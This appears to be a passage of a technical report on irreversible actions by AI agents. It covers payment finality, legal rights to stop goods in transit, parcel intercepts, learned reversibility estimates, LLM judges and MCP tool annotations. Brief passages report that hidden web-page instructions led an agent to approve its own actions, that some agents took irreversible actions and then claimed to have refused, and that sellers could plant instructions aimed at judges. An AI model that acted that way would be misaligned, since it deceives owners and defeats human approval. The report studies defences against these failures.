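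An agent could read three fixed labels more easily than a probability, and "PENDING_FINALITY" might discourage it from paying twice. But each operator sets its own threshold, so one could report "SETTLED" after 13 seconds and another after 16 minutes for the same kind of payment. Hopley does not allow a block count in place of the label, so an agent selling something valuable would have to check the blockchain itself to apply a stricter standard. The draft acknowledges that a dishonest operator could mark a payment as settled and never correct the record. None of the three labels shows a payer whether anyone could still return the money.

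Other drafts cover related problems. Vauban Research's *x402 V2 Payment Lifecycle Finite State Machine* (2026) links the records of a payment from intent through settlement to a refund claim. That version expired in November. Toraman's *Settlement Evidence for Human-Approved Agent Payments* (2026) proposes a signed record connecting a person's approval to the transfer that later appeared on the blockchain, which could help settle disputes about what the person approved.

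*A Signed Instruction Is Not Settlement* (Das, 2026) makes the proposal closest to a confirmation gate. Das argues that a payment with a valid signature can still be wrong, because the signature does not show that anyone authorised this amount to this recipient for this purpose. Lobstar Wilde's transfer, for example, had a valid signature but the wrong amount.

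## Goods in transit: when a shipment can still be stopped

Goods take days or weeks to arrive, so an owner usually has more time to correct an agent's mistaken order than to correct an instant transfer or a blockchain payment. But a shipment doesn't become final at a single moment. Stopping it costs more at each stage, and an attempt can fail because the truck has already reached its destination. The right to stop goods usually belongs to the sender, so it helps owners whose agents ship goods much more than owners whose agents buy them.

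### One order, from purchase to delivery

Suppose a shop in Utrecht asks its agent to order 100 lamps at 20 euros each from a supplier in New York, and the agent orders 1,000. The lamps fill a small shipping container, which will go by sea to Rotterdam.

The shop can generally withdraw its order until the supplier accepts it. Many ordering systems accept within seconds, and after that the shop needs the supplier's consent or a cancellation clause in the contract. Suppliers often allow cancellation until warehouse staff start picking the goods from the shelves. If the shop cancels after packing, staff have to unpack 900 lamps and put them back.

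Sellers often mark an order as "shipped" when they print the label, which can be a day before the carrier collects the package. An agent that takes "shipped" to mean it is too late to stop the order may give up while the lamps are still in the warehouse.

After the trucking company collects the container, the next deadlines are the shipping line's separate cut-offs for the documents, the container's verified weight and its arrival at the terminal, usually between one and several days before the ship leaves. Removing 900 lamps at this stage changes the verified weight, which the line must have before it can load the container. It also changes the cargo details that the line must send to EU customs at least 24 hours before loading. Airlines have similar cut-offs, typically some hours before a flight. Once the ship has left, nobody can unload the container before the next port. In Rotterdam,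 customs must release the lamps before a truck can take them to Utrecht.

The table gives hypothetical costs for returning the 900 surplus lamps, assuming that the supplier's price includes freight to Rotterdam and that at every stage the supplier agrees to refund that price minus its extra costs.

| Point reached | Who can stop the lamps | What a return involves | Illustrative cost in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
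| Supplier has accepted the order | Supplier | Changing the quantity | 0 |
| Warehouse has packed the lamps | Supplier | Unpacking and restocking (200) | 200 |
| Trucking company has the container | Supplier, through the trucking company | Also the truck's return trip (400) | 600 |
| Port cut-off has passed | Supplier, through the shipping line | Also removal from the terminal and a cancelled booking (800) | 1,400 |
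| Ship has left | Whoever holds the bill of lading | Restocking and trucking (600), freight both ways (4,000), port handling (900) | 5,500 |
| Customs has released the lamps | The shop, once it has surrendered the bill | Also duty and clearance costs (800) | 6,300 |
| Shop has received the lamps | The shop, if the supplier will take them back | Also collection and repacking (700) | 7,000 |

The cost rises most when the ship leaves, because the lamps then have to cross the Atlantic twice. Returning them is then no longer the cheapest remedy. If the shop can sell the surplus to other retailers at 15 euros a lamp, it loses 4,500 euros, compared with 5,500 for a return. Apart from storage, the loss from reselling is the same whether the shop notices the mistake while the lamps are at sea or a week after delivery. As with surplus shares, the loss depends largely on how easily the owner can resell.

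If the lamps carry the shop's logo, the supplier cannot restock them and other retailers will not want them. The shop could then lose most of the 18,000 euros as soon as the factory starts work, before the order reaches the warehouse. A gate based only on the shipping stage would miss this risk.

For the ordinary lamps, an agent could usefully tell its owner about the order straight away and say how late it can be cancelled cheaply. That deadline is hard to find out because the port cut-off varies from voyage to voyage and can move if the ship is late. The supplier will usually know it before the shop does.

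### Who has the right to stop goods

Stoppage in transit is a seller's right to stop goods that are already with a carrier. In American law it comes from section 2-705 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Seller's Stoppage of Delivery in Transit or Otherwise* (2014). Like settlement finality, the right mainly concerns insolvency. A seller who discovers that the buyer is insolvent may stop a shipment of any size. If the buyer has only repudiated the contract or missed a payment due before delivery, the shipment must be at least a carload, truckload or planeload.

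As the buyer, the Utrecht shop has no right to stop the lamps under this section, even if its contract adopts New York's code. If it told the supplier that it refuses to accept the surplus, that would probably count as repudiation and allow the supplier to stop a full container, but the supplier could also claim damages for breach of contract. Calling the trucking company would not help either, because a carrier that has issued a non-negotiable bill of lading has to obey a request to stop only if it comes from the sender.

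The seller's right to stop a shipment ends when the buyer receives the goods. It can end sooner, for example if a warehouse tells the buyer that it is holding the goods for them. The seller must notify the carrier early enough that the carrier can prevent delivery with reasonable diligence, and must pay any resulting charges or damages.

The right to control goods can change hands while they are at sea. The shipping line often issues a negotiable bill of lading, a document that entitles its lawful holder to collect the container. The supplier may send the bill to a bank, which releases it to the shop in return for payment. The supplier can no longer stop the goods under section 2-705 once it has transferred the bill to the shop. Even before then, the line need not obey the supplier until the supplier surrenders the bill. Lines usually issue three originals and generally want all three back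 before changing a container's destination, because someone else might hold any missing original.

An agent could locate the lamps by tracking the ship, but it could not determine who can redirect them. If the shop holds the bill of lading, it can sell the lamps while they are at sea by endorsing the bill to another retailer. But the bill covers the whole container, so selling 900 lamps and keeping 100 would take extra paperwork.

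If the supplier were in Poland and sent the lamps by truck, the CMR convention on international road transport would apply. The British *Carriage of Goods by Road Act 1965* reproduces its text. Article 12 of the convention lets the sender stop the goods, change the place of delivery or name a different recipient. The sender keeps one copy of the consignment note, and a second copy travels with the goods. The sender loses this right when the recipient receives the second copy, or demands it and the goods after they arrive.

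To use the right, the sender must write the new instructions on its copy of the note, present it to the carrier and cover the carrier's costs. legalguide.ie's *Rights & Duties* adds that these costs may include lost profits. The instructions must not disrupt the carrier's normal work, and must still be possible when they reach the person who has to carry them out. If the sender calls the carrier's office at noon and the driver finishes unloading before the office can reach him or her, the sender loses the goods despite having had a valid right to stop them.

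The instructions also must not divide the consignment. The Polish supplier could stop all 1,000 lamps, but it could not require the driver to deliver 100 and bring back 900. However, the convention allows the sender to require a separate consignment note for each lot. If the supplier sent the lamps as ten lots of 100, each with its own note, it could stop nine lots and let the driver deliver the other.

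A buyer can have the right of disposal from the start if the sender writes this on the consignment note. The shop's agent could ask for that entry when it places the order. The owner could then redirect the truck without the supplier's help, though the shop would still owe the supplier for the lamps.

The Montreal Convention gives the sender of international air cargo a similar right. The sender may withdraw the cargo at the airport of departure or destination, stop it at any landing on the way, or have it delivered to someone else or returned. On a non-stop flight, nobody can act on the instruction between take-off and landing. The sender should still give it during the flight, because the recipient can normally demand the cargo as soon as it arrives, and the sender's right then ends. The right revives if the recipient refuses the cargo or the airline cannot reach them.

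### What parcel carriers promise

Smaller orders usually travel as parcels, and the big parcel carriers sell a service for stopping them. Parcel Industry's *UPS Changes the Delivery Game with New Intercept Service* gives the example of a manufacturer that realises after sending a shipment that every box contains two left shoes. Section 2-705 would not normally help this manufacturer, because its customer has done nothing wrong, but UPS's service, Delivery Intercept, does not depend on the customer's conduct.

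The service comes with no guarantee. Under UPS's US terms, a shipper can ask at any time before delivery for a domestic package to be returned, rerouted or held. UPS will comply "in its sole and unlimited discretion where practicable" and accepts no liability if it fails or refuses. The shipper must also have uploaded the package's details electronically by the time UPS received it. An agent that skips this step when it books a shipment gives up the chance to intercept the package later.

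The US Postal Service will not intercept a parcel that is already out for delivery, so the owner's last chance to stop it may pass on the morning of delivery day. Its *Terms of Use Agreement* promises only "commercially reasonable efforts" and excludes international mail and anything that needs a customs form.

| Service | Sender's fee for a return | When the sender can ask |
|---|---|---|
| UPS, United States | 21 dollars online or 27 by phone, plus transport | Before delivery |
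| UPS, Europe | 4 euros online or 6 by phone, plus VAT and transport | Before delivery |
| USPS | 19.45 dollars, plus any postage | Before the parcel is out for delivery |

UPS's American fees come from its *Revised Rates for Value-Added Services and Other Charges* (2025) and took effect that December. Its European fees come from *Delivery Change Requests* (2026) and have applied since June. USPS announced its fee in the Federal Register (2025) and left it unchanged in July 2026, according to its *Policies, Procedures, and Forms Updates*.

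The American carriers charge for each package, so a large mistake is expensive to correct. If an American shop had ordered the 1,000 lamps by UPS, packed four to a box, the supplier would have to intercept 225 boxes at 21 dollars each, for a total of 4,725 dollars before transport. But it could let the other 25 boxes through, whereas the road convention would not have allowed it to split a single consignment.

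UPS and USPS charge for a request to stop a shipment only if they complete it, so asking early costs the sender little, even if the chance of success is low.

Redirecting a parcel can also be a way to steal it. Under its terms, UPS is not liable for following an intercept request from an unauthorised person unless the shipper has asked it to restrict requests made by phone and email. FedEx's 2026 Canadian terms disclaim liability for following or ignoring delivery instructions, including those from people who only claim to represent the sender or recipient. A thief who hijacked a retailer's agent could therefore redirect the retailer's outgoing parcels and leave it with the loss. A gate should treat a change of address as a new shipment, even if the carrier's software lists it next to "return to sender" as a delivery correction.

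Under the CMR convention, a trucking company that fails to carry out a sender's valid instructions is liable for the resulting loss, and a contract cannot remove that liability. But the Montreal Convention lets airlines vary the sender's right to stop a shipment by an express term in the air waybill or cargo receipt. An agent that relied only on the treaty could therefore be wrong about whether a particular air shipment can be stopped.

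The recipient also has some control over a parcel. Under UPS's US terms, a business that UPS has notified of a delivery can ask for the package to be returned before the first delivery attempt, while a private customer can ask only after the attempt. In Europe, UPS doesn't charge recipients for a return to sender. A recipient can also refuse the goods at the door, and under both conventions control then goes back to the sender.

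Refusing a delivery does not cancel the sale, and someone has to pay for return shipping. Turn 14 Distribution, an American car parts distributor, says in *Requesting a Redirect* that it deducts the carrier's fees for a refused shipment from the customer's credit. A buyer who refuses to pay import duty creates a similar bill. Under FedEx's Canadian terms, the sender is ultimately responsible for the duty. If the sender won't pay either, FedEx may return the shipment and charge the sender for shipping both ways. The supplier would then have good reason to claim the money from the buyer whose agent made the mistake.

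### Returning goods after delivery

After delivery, the owner's position depends on whether the seller has to take the goods back. The Utrecht shop must rely on its contract or the supplier's goodwill, because the EU's 14-day right of withdrawal protects only consumers. Paying by card would not help much either, since a chargeback for undelivered goods does not cover lamps that arrived as ordered.

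A consumer whose agent ordered ten lamps instead of one can withdraw from the purchase under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive. This right of withdrawal applies even before the lamps arrive, so the consumer doesn't need to intercept the delivery. After withdrawing, the consumer has 14 days to send the lamps back. The seller must refund the price and the standard delivery charge, but can wait until it has the lamps or proof that the consumer has sent them.

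A consumer who withdraws from a purchase normally pays for the return, which can cost more than a cheap lamp is worth. The seller can also reduce the refund if the consumer has used the goods more than necessary to check what they are and how they work. An agent that spots its own mistake should therefore tell the owner before anyone starts using the surplus lamps.

Since June 2026, shops that sell online to EU consumers have had to provide a clearly labelled withdrawal function on their websites. This was meant to make withdrawing as easy as buying, and it should also help agents correct mistaken purchases. The right of withdrawal still does not cover goods that the Directive excludes, such as made-to-order goods, food and flowers that spoil quickly, and sealed products that can't be returned for hygiene reasons once opened.

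The exception for custom-made goods applies from the moment of purchase. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a German customer who ordered a fitted kitchen at a trade fair and then tried to withdraw. The seller had not yet begun to make the kitchen, so cancelling might have cost it very little. The court held that the customer still had no right to withdraw, because the exception depends on the nature of the goods and not on how far production has got. It reasoned that both sides need to know from the outset whether the right exists. An agent shopping for a European consumer should therefore ask before ordering anything made to measure, even if the shop will not start work for weeks.

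## Learned estimates of irreversibility

A learned estimate is a score or verdict from a trained model, or from a language model acting as a judge, on whether anyone can undo an action. It appeals to developers because they don't have to look up a port cut-off or a card network's time limits. The best results come from simulated robots and games, where a program can make thousands of mistakes and soon see which ones it can reverse. An agent that pays invoices cannot practise like that, and its screen often does not show whether a payment can be reversed.

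### Learning the way back

In reinforcement learning, a program takes actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring higher rewards. A robot that learns this way usually has to start each attempt from the same position, so a person has to step in whenever it falls over or knocks something off the table. Engineers can write rules against such accidents, but they end up needing more and more rules. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, give the example of a robot that should avoid hitting itself, except when clapping.

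Their method trains two policies, which are rules for choosing the next action. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy tries to return to the start. The program also learns a value, Q_reset(s, a), for taking action a in state s. If the reward is 1 for getting back and 0 for failing, this value is the probability that the reset policy will get back. If the value for the next action is below a threshold, Q_min, the program does not take the action, and the reset policy takes over. With a threshold of 0.4, the robot could take a step that leaves a 60% chance of return but not one that leaves 30%. This works like a confirmation gate with a trained model in place of the person.

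The values are unreliable in unfamiliar states, so Eysenbach and colleagues usually trained 20 separate estimates and combined them. With only one estimate, the program failed to learn to push a puck to a target.

In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78% without making the task take longer to solve. On the puck task, the method learned more slowly than ordinary training but eventually matched it with half the resets. A simulated runner on a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets and ended up performing better, partly because it spent less time stuck at the bottom.

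These experiments were all run in simulation, where a fall does no damage. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the program cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. Their method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, so breaking a wine glass counts the same as pushing a block out of reach. A payment gate built this way would give a loss of €1 the same weight as a loss of €5,000.

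### Learning which event comes first

Someone shown two photographs of an egg, one whole and one broken, can tell which came first, but can't do the same for photographs of a door open and closed, because people open and close doors all the time. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, use this difference to estimate reversibility without training a reset policy.

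"There Is No Turning Back" defines an action's degree of reversibility as the highest probability, over all possible policies, of returning to the state in which the agent took it. An action is reversible if this probability is 1 and irreversible if it is 0. Calculating the probability exactly is usually too hard, so the paper trains a classifier on an easier task, which is to predict which of two shuffled observations from the same run came first. The data needs no manual labels because the recording gives the correct order.

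The classifier's output, ψ(s, s′), is the estimated probability that s′ comes after s when both occur in a run. A value near 0.5 means the two states have no consistent order, and a value near 1 means s′ almost always comes after s. The program treats a change from s to s′ as irreversible if ψ(s, s′) exceeds a threshold, β. A β close to 1 includes only changes that almost never reverse, while a β just above 0.5 also includes changes that are only difficult to reverse.

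Grinsztajn and colleagues prove a link between this order and the chance of getting back. Let φ̄ be the average probability, over the states that an action can lead to, that the original state comes after the new one. Then

φ̄ ≥ φ_π / 2,

where φ_π is the program's chance of returning under its current policy, π. If φ̄ is 0.05, that chance is at most 10%.

A low score therefore shows that this program is unlikely to get back to the earlier state, but another program might be able to. To rule that out, the proof requires the program to take every available action with probability at least ρ. If a way back exists and takes K steps, φ̄ is then at least ρ^K / 2. With ρ at 1% and a way back of three steps, this minimum is 0.0000005, which no classifier could distinguish from zero. An agent that never filed a recall would learn to treat all its payments as irreversible, even if the rulebook allowed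 recalls.

A program can use the estimate to penalise actions that are hard to reverse, or to reject them and draw another action until one passes. In a standard test, the program moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. With no reward except the penalty, a program learned to balance the pole for the full 200 steps. In a version that lasted up to 50,000 steps, a program that chose actions at random but rejected the hard-to-reverse ones kept the pole up seemingly indefinitely. Two conventionally trained programs lasted at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps.

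Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, is a harder test because a box pushed against a wall may be stuck for good. In one position, the player needs at least 17 moves to free the box and return to the start. With the penalty, the program consistently solved all 1,000 levels in the test set.

In another experiment, the program had to cross a garden without stepping on the grass, because stepping on it would spoil it permanently. With the filter, the program spoiled no grass while learning the task. But the filter had learned from earlier runs in which a program moved at random and spoiled grass. That damage doesn't matter in a simulated garden, but collecting data by making random payments from a real bank account would be expensive.

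### Asking for help, and going back a step

A person can also tell the program which states are irreversible, but labelling every state takes too long. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) proposes PAINT, a method that needs far fewer labels. Suppose a robot arm pushes a mug off the table at step 700 of a 1,000-step run. Every state before step 700 is reversible, and every state from then on is irreversible for the robot. The person therefore only has to find the first irreversible state, and can do so by repeatedly halving the range. Step 500 is reversible, so they check step 750 next. That is irreversible, so they check step 625, and so on. About ten answers are enough to label the whole run.

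PAINT trains a classifier on these labels. When the classifier's score for the current state falls below 0.5, the robot requests a reset from a person, who labels the latest run at the same time. In a maze, an average of 3,260 labels covered 200,000 states. On two object-handling tasks, the robot needed 80 and 124 resets, roughly one for every 25,000 steps. Both counts were far lower than with *Leave no Trace* or the precedence method.

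The maze classifier correctly marked the path to the goal as reversible, but it marked everywhere else as a trap, including places the robot could easily have left. This error helped the robot, which had no reason to leave the path. In a confirmation gate, the same error would produce needless prompts for any harmless action the classifier had not seen before.

In PAINT, the robot also requests help only once it seems to be stuck, because a person can still pick up the mug. If a gate paused an agent only after it had sent a wire, the pause would come too late.

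Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, keep a running estimate, Φ(s, a), for each action in each state. After an action, the program watches whether it returns to the earlier state within K steps. It records y = 1 if it does and y = 0 if it does not, then updates the estimate:

Φ ← (1 − α)Φ + αy.

With α at 0.01, as in the paper's experiments, an estimate of 0.5 rises to 0.505 after a return and falls to 0.495 otherwise. The method penalizes actions with a low estimate. It also has a rollback, which restores the program's previous state if an action turns out much worse than expected.

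They tested the method on two simple games for 100,000 rounds each. In one, the program crosses a grid beside a cliff. In the other, it drives a taxi and loses points for trying to pick up or drop off a passenger in the wrong place. The table shows averages per round, and scores closer to zero are better.

| Version | Falls from the cliff | Cliff score | Illegal taxi actions | Taxi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
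| Ordinary learning | 2.209 | −399.8 | 110.2 | −1,652.9 |
| Reversibility estimate only | 2.378 | −427.5 | 111.8 | −1,686.1 |
| Rollback only | 0.004 | −174.9 | 0.03 | −551.8 |
| Full method | 0.004 | −179.8 | 0.07 | −567.1 |

All of the improvement came from the rollback. The estimate on its own made the program slightly worse than ordinary learning, and adding it to the rollback lowered the score in both games. In the taxi game, the full method used 111.5 rollbacks per round, almost exactly the number of illegal actions under ordinary learning. This suggests the program tried illegal actions about as often as before, and the simulator undid them.

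A payment agent has no such simulator. It cannot return to its previous state after wiring money to a stranger, so it would have only the estimate, which was the part of the method that did not help. This result covers only one method on two small games, and the precedence results show that other estimates can work well. Still, it is a reason to check whether a reported safety gain comes from predicting which actions are irreversible or from being able to undo actions.

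Researchers are still working on this problem for robots and other programs that must learn without resets. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), for example, is a benchmark with reversibility as one of its dimensions. According to Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, a plain-language account of the precedence method, estimating reversibility requires "a working knowledge of the physics of the environment". For payments, it requires knowledge of contracts and rulebooks, which a language model can read.

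### A judge for the doubtful cases

A language-model judge needs no practice runs. A developer describes in a prompt what counts as irreversible, and the model classifies each action before the agent takes it. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype in which the developer first sorts the types of action into three groups, and the judge is used only for doubtful cases.

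| Group | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Always irreversible | Uploading a file | The user must approve it |
| Maybe irreversible | Clicking a button | A language model decides whether to ask the user |
| Never irreversible | Scrolling a page | The agent goes ahead |

With the fixed list, the judge doesn't have to evaluate every scroll. But a web agent does most of its important work by clicking, and the same kind of click can open a menu or send 5,000 euros, so the judge must still evaluate almost all the difficult cases.

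Twelve people tried the system on tasks that included ordering a pizza. Six thought the approval for adding an item to the cart was unnecessary. They were right that this step is easy to reverse, since a user can remove the item. Several participants did want to approve payments, and two preferred more approvals than were strictly needed.

The prototype also faced 24 attacks, such as fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions for the agent. None succeeded under the default settings. This result can't be attributed to the judge alone, because the agent also ran in an isolated environment without the user's passwords, and the user had to approve changes of plan. With these protections switched off, hidden instructions caused the agent to log in to its own control page and approve its own actions, so an approval button is a weak safeguard if the agent can reach it.

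These tests measured whether the system was useful, easy to use and resistant to attack, but not how often the judge correctly identified an irreversible click. Measuring that would require a set of correct answers. Mozannar and colleagues mention a similar difficulty in tuning when the agent should ask for help, because there was no ground truth for the right moment to interrupt.

### How accurate judges are

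Current models reliably stop before types of action a developer has named in advance, but few studies directly test whether they recognise an irreversible action that nobody has named. The judge in *POLAR* is an exception, and most other evidence from 2026 concerns related skills.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents know when not to act. In some tasks, the instructions or tool descriptions contain the reason to stop. In others, the agent can discover it only by using its tools. Some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. With a payment, this could be worse than a visible mistake, because the owner might believe the claim and not ask the bank for the money back. But the agent may have known that the action was final and overlooked the reason not to take it, so the failure does not show that it misjudged reversibility.

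In other tests, judges grade an agent's tool calls. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) lists earlier results in which judges agreed with people 87.1% of the time in one case and 88 to 96% in another. It criticizes these figures as single averages from small samples, which do not show how reliability changes with task difficulty.

In a general classification task in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), LLM judges were right about 96 to 97% of the time overall but only 62 to 66% of the time on ambiguous items, depending on the prompt. With the basic prompt, ambiguous items accounted for 359 of the 406 errors. Changing the models' reasoning effort made almost no difference to accuracy on these items, which was 64.2% at the default setting and 64.5% at the low one.

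The task did not involve payments, so the exact numbers may not carry over. The pattern is still a concern for a design like Magentic-UI's, in which the judge reviews only the doubtful actions. A judge chosen for its 96% average might perform much closer to 64% on those actions.

A judge's verdicts can also change when its developer replaces the underlying model. Rulebooks change too, but usually on an announced date. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which draws on 14,882 judgements, found that a new model ranks some items in a different order, so no single adjustment to the scores can restore the old results. The paper recommends testing each new judge on a fixed set of examples before relying on it. For a payment gate, that set could include a wire, a scheduled transfer and a card purchase for which the developer already knows the rules.

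### Two payments behind one button

Suppose an American company's bank sends some payments through ACH and others by wire, but uses the same payment page for both and does not show which method it will use. The page shows the supplier's name, an account number, the amount of $5,000 and a "Pay" button. If the account number is wrong, the company can try to reverse an ACH payment but can only ask for a wire to be returned.

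A model whose only input is this page has to give both payments the same score. Suppose that 80% of the payments go through ACH, and that the company can recover 90% of mistaken ACH payments but only 10% of mistaken wires. A well-trained model would then estimate the chance of recovery at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for every payment. No threshold can separate the wires from the ACH payments, because a gate set at 0.5 would let every payment through, including the wires, and one set at 0.8 would stop every payment, including those sent by ACH.

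Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, derive the general point from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. An agent that cannot represent the difference between two states of its environment cannot respond to them differently, however many actions it has available. A more capable model would not help here, because the fact it needs is not in its input.

The mathematics behind PAINT leads to the same conclusion. Xie and colleagues prove that a program trained with an imperfect classifier falls short of the best possible result by at most

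2δ(R_max − R_min + ε) / (1 − γ)².

Here δ is the classifier's largest error on any state, R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards, ε is an extra penalty for irreversible states, and γ determines how much future rewards count. If two states look identical but one is reversible (1) and the other is not (0), the classifier gives both the same score, so δ is at least 0.5. With γ at 0.99, a common choice, the formula then allows a shortfall of at least 10,000 times the range of rewards. The shortfall can never exceed 100 times that range anyway, so the guarantee provides no useful limit in this case.

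The agent could try to learn the difference by experiment, but it would have to send real money to the wrong accounts and then try to recover it. PAINT's 80 resets on one of its tasks took few resources, whereas 80 mistaken payments of 5,000 dollars would put 400,000 dollars at risk. The agent could afford to send one cent each time, but a stranger who returns a cent may not return 5,000 dollars.

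The results would also arrive slowly, because a European bank has 15 banking business days to answer a recall, and by then the agent may have taken thousands of other actions. A method like *Learning to Undo*, which checks for a return within a few steps, would record the payment as irreversible long before the bank answered. It could also wrongly record a payment as reversible. If paying the stranger lowers the company's balance from 20,000 to 15,000 dollars and a customer then pays in 5,000, the account looks as it did before, although the stranger still has the money.

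A simulated bank would solve the problems of cost and delay. But its programmer would first have to code the rules for ACH and wire transfers, and a gate could read those rules directly without training.

Past records are a more promising source. The precedence classifier can learn entirely from existing data, and banks have records of how thousands of recall requests ended. A model trained on those records might predict that a company will probably return a mistaken payment and that the holder of a week-old account will not, which is information no rulebook contains. However, the data is hard to obtain because banks publish little of it.

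### What a judge can read

The payment page example gives the judge very little information. A real agent may also have the invoice, earlier emails from the supplier and a list of past payments. A judge can then notice if the account number differs from the one on the last six invoices.

*Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of checking into a procedure. Before each action that would change something, the model predicts the intended effect and lists specific ways the action could be wrong. It then tests each possible error against what it has already seen, or against information it can look up without changing anything. The agent acts only if it rules out every error on the list. For the invoice, one possible error might be that the account belongs to somebody else, which the agent could check against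 the supplier's previous bill.

Oh and colleagues argue that ordinary checks miss many errors because they only look for signs that an action is right. Their method outperformed stronger baselines that also had worked examples and extra reasoning. But it checks whether an action is wrong, not whether it can be reversed. An owner needs to know both, because a payment that looks slightly suspicious deserves a pause if it is a wire but may not if the bank can cancel it until tomorrow.

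A judge can also apply a rule to facts that are missing from payment and shipping records. EU consumers normally have no right to withdraw from a purchase of made-to-measure goods, but a shop's software may list a made-to-measure curtain as an ordinary product. A judge that reads "cut to your window's dimensions" on the product page could recognise that this rule applies.

But the seller writes that page and profits from the sale. A dishonest shop could add "free returns within 90 days" or instructions aimed at the judge. The judge should therefore give less weight to a seller's claims than to the law or the card network's rules, which the seller cannot edit.

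A developer can give the judge those rules as well. For the payment page, a few lines on ACH reversals and wires would be enough if the bank's software also showed the agent which route it would use. An agent could often get this fact with a harmless query, in line with Wang and colleagues' advice to run quick probes of an unfamiliar system before doing anything important. But once the gate has both the route and the rule, ordinary software can look up the answer without a judge.

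*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) sets up this comparison for a different task, spotting citations of clauses that a newer version has replaced. Some judges receive the old and new clauses, and others also receive a line from a record of which clauses are in force. The reference is a simple lookup in the same record, without a language model. The paper also tests damaged versions of the record, with a quarter or half of the links removed or with false links added.

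A similar test for payments would show how much a judge adds to a table of recall rules. If the table were complete and correct, the judge could add little on the rules themselves and might introduce mistakes. If the table had no entry for a new payment method, a judge that could read the provider's terms might still work out the recall rule.

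## Declared records of what can be undone

A declared record is a written entry that states whether and how anyone can undo the effect of a tool or a type of action. Ordinary software reads the entry before each call and decides whether the agent may go ahead. The same call gets the same decision every time, and a person can look up the reason. Magentic-UI used a simple version, a fixed list that marked uploading a file as always irreversible. But somebody has to write the entries, and if an entry is wrong, an agent can repeat the same mistake thousands of times.

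### The hints that tools already carry

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A server, such as one run by a bank, offers the tools, and the software around the model (the client, or host) calls them. Since March 2025, servers have been able to attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. If a server omits a hint, the client should assume the riskier answer, according to the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

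| Hint | Question it answers | Assumed answer if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave everything unchanged? | No |
| destructiveHint | If it makes changes, can they be destructive, rather than only adding something? | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the call with the same arguments? | No |
| openWorldHint | Does the tool deal with outside parties? | Yes |

None of these questions is about whether an action can be undone. The Model Context Protocol reference for C# developers contrasts destructive updates with additive ones, and a payment adds an entry to a ledger without overwriting anything. A bank could therefore honestly mark its payment tool as non-destructive. A client that asked for confirmation only before destructive calls would then let a 5,000-euro instant transfer through.

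A server can also provide false hints, for example by marking a tool as read-only when it deletes files, so clients must treat hints as untrusted unless they trust the server. When developers first discussed the hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what use a client could make of a flag it could not trust. The blog post's answer is that a hint should still be useful if some servers get it wrong. If a hint is useful only when it is true, it is a contract, and something stronger than a hint has to enforce it. A promise that a payment is refundable is a contract in this sense, because the owner loses money if it is false.

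*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no hints on 1,626 of 2,766 tools (58.8%). Servers annotated either all their tools or none. Existing hints may not reflect a deliberate choice. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) found that 52.8% of 98,291 tools had a destructive hint but were also marked read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. Excluding one dominant publisher, the share was 26.0%.

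Even a correct record has no effect if the client never pauses to check it. Of 41 open-source hosts in *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), 32 had no approval step by default, though operators can add one.

Developers have proposed richer hints. An interest group led by engineers from GitHub and OpenAI is considering whether to let hints change from one call to the next, according to Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*. That would suit a payment tool that can send money either immediately or next week. But the protocol's July 2026 revision did not change the hints, as Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) shows. For now, a server can put its own fields, such as an undo window, in a general-purpose area called `_meta`, but off-the-shelf clients will ignore fields they aren't built to read.

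### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi propose Reversibility Classes, which sort each call by what it would take to recover from it, assuming the call works as intended.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify the owner |
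| R2, compensable | A known further action with a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation is possible | Never act without a person's authorisation |

R1 requires exact restoration in Waghmare and Sufi's strict sense, which has three conditions: a full record of the earlier state, the power to restore that state unaided, and no outside observer. An audit log can meet the first condition without meeting the other two.

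A tool's record starts with the class of its broadest effect. Rules can assign a lower class to calls with particular arguments. Each rule should recognise a specific safe form, because the absence of an obviously dangerous word is weak evidence that a call is safe. For example, a database query that starts with "SELECT" normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes data. A tool with no record and no trusted hints counts as R4. Optional fields cover compensation, undo windows and whether anyone has reviewed the entry.

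One payment tool could produce calls in four of these classes. A transfer scheduled for next week is close to R1, because the owner can cancel it before the payee receives anything. Buying a shirt from a shop with a reliable returns policy is R2. An instant transfer to a stranger is R3, because only an outside process can bring the money back and the stranger may refuse. Sending tokens to a blockchain address that nobody has the key to is R4.

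MCP's hints cannot express these differences. Waghmare and Sufi mapped the hints to classes. A read-only tool became R0, and a tool that changes something and deals with outside parties became R4. No combination of hints produced R2. Under this mapping, all four payments above would be R4 if the bank or shop filled in the hints honestly.

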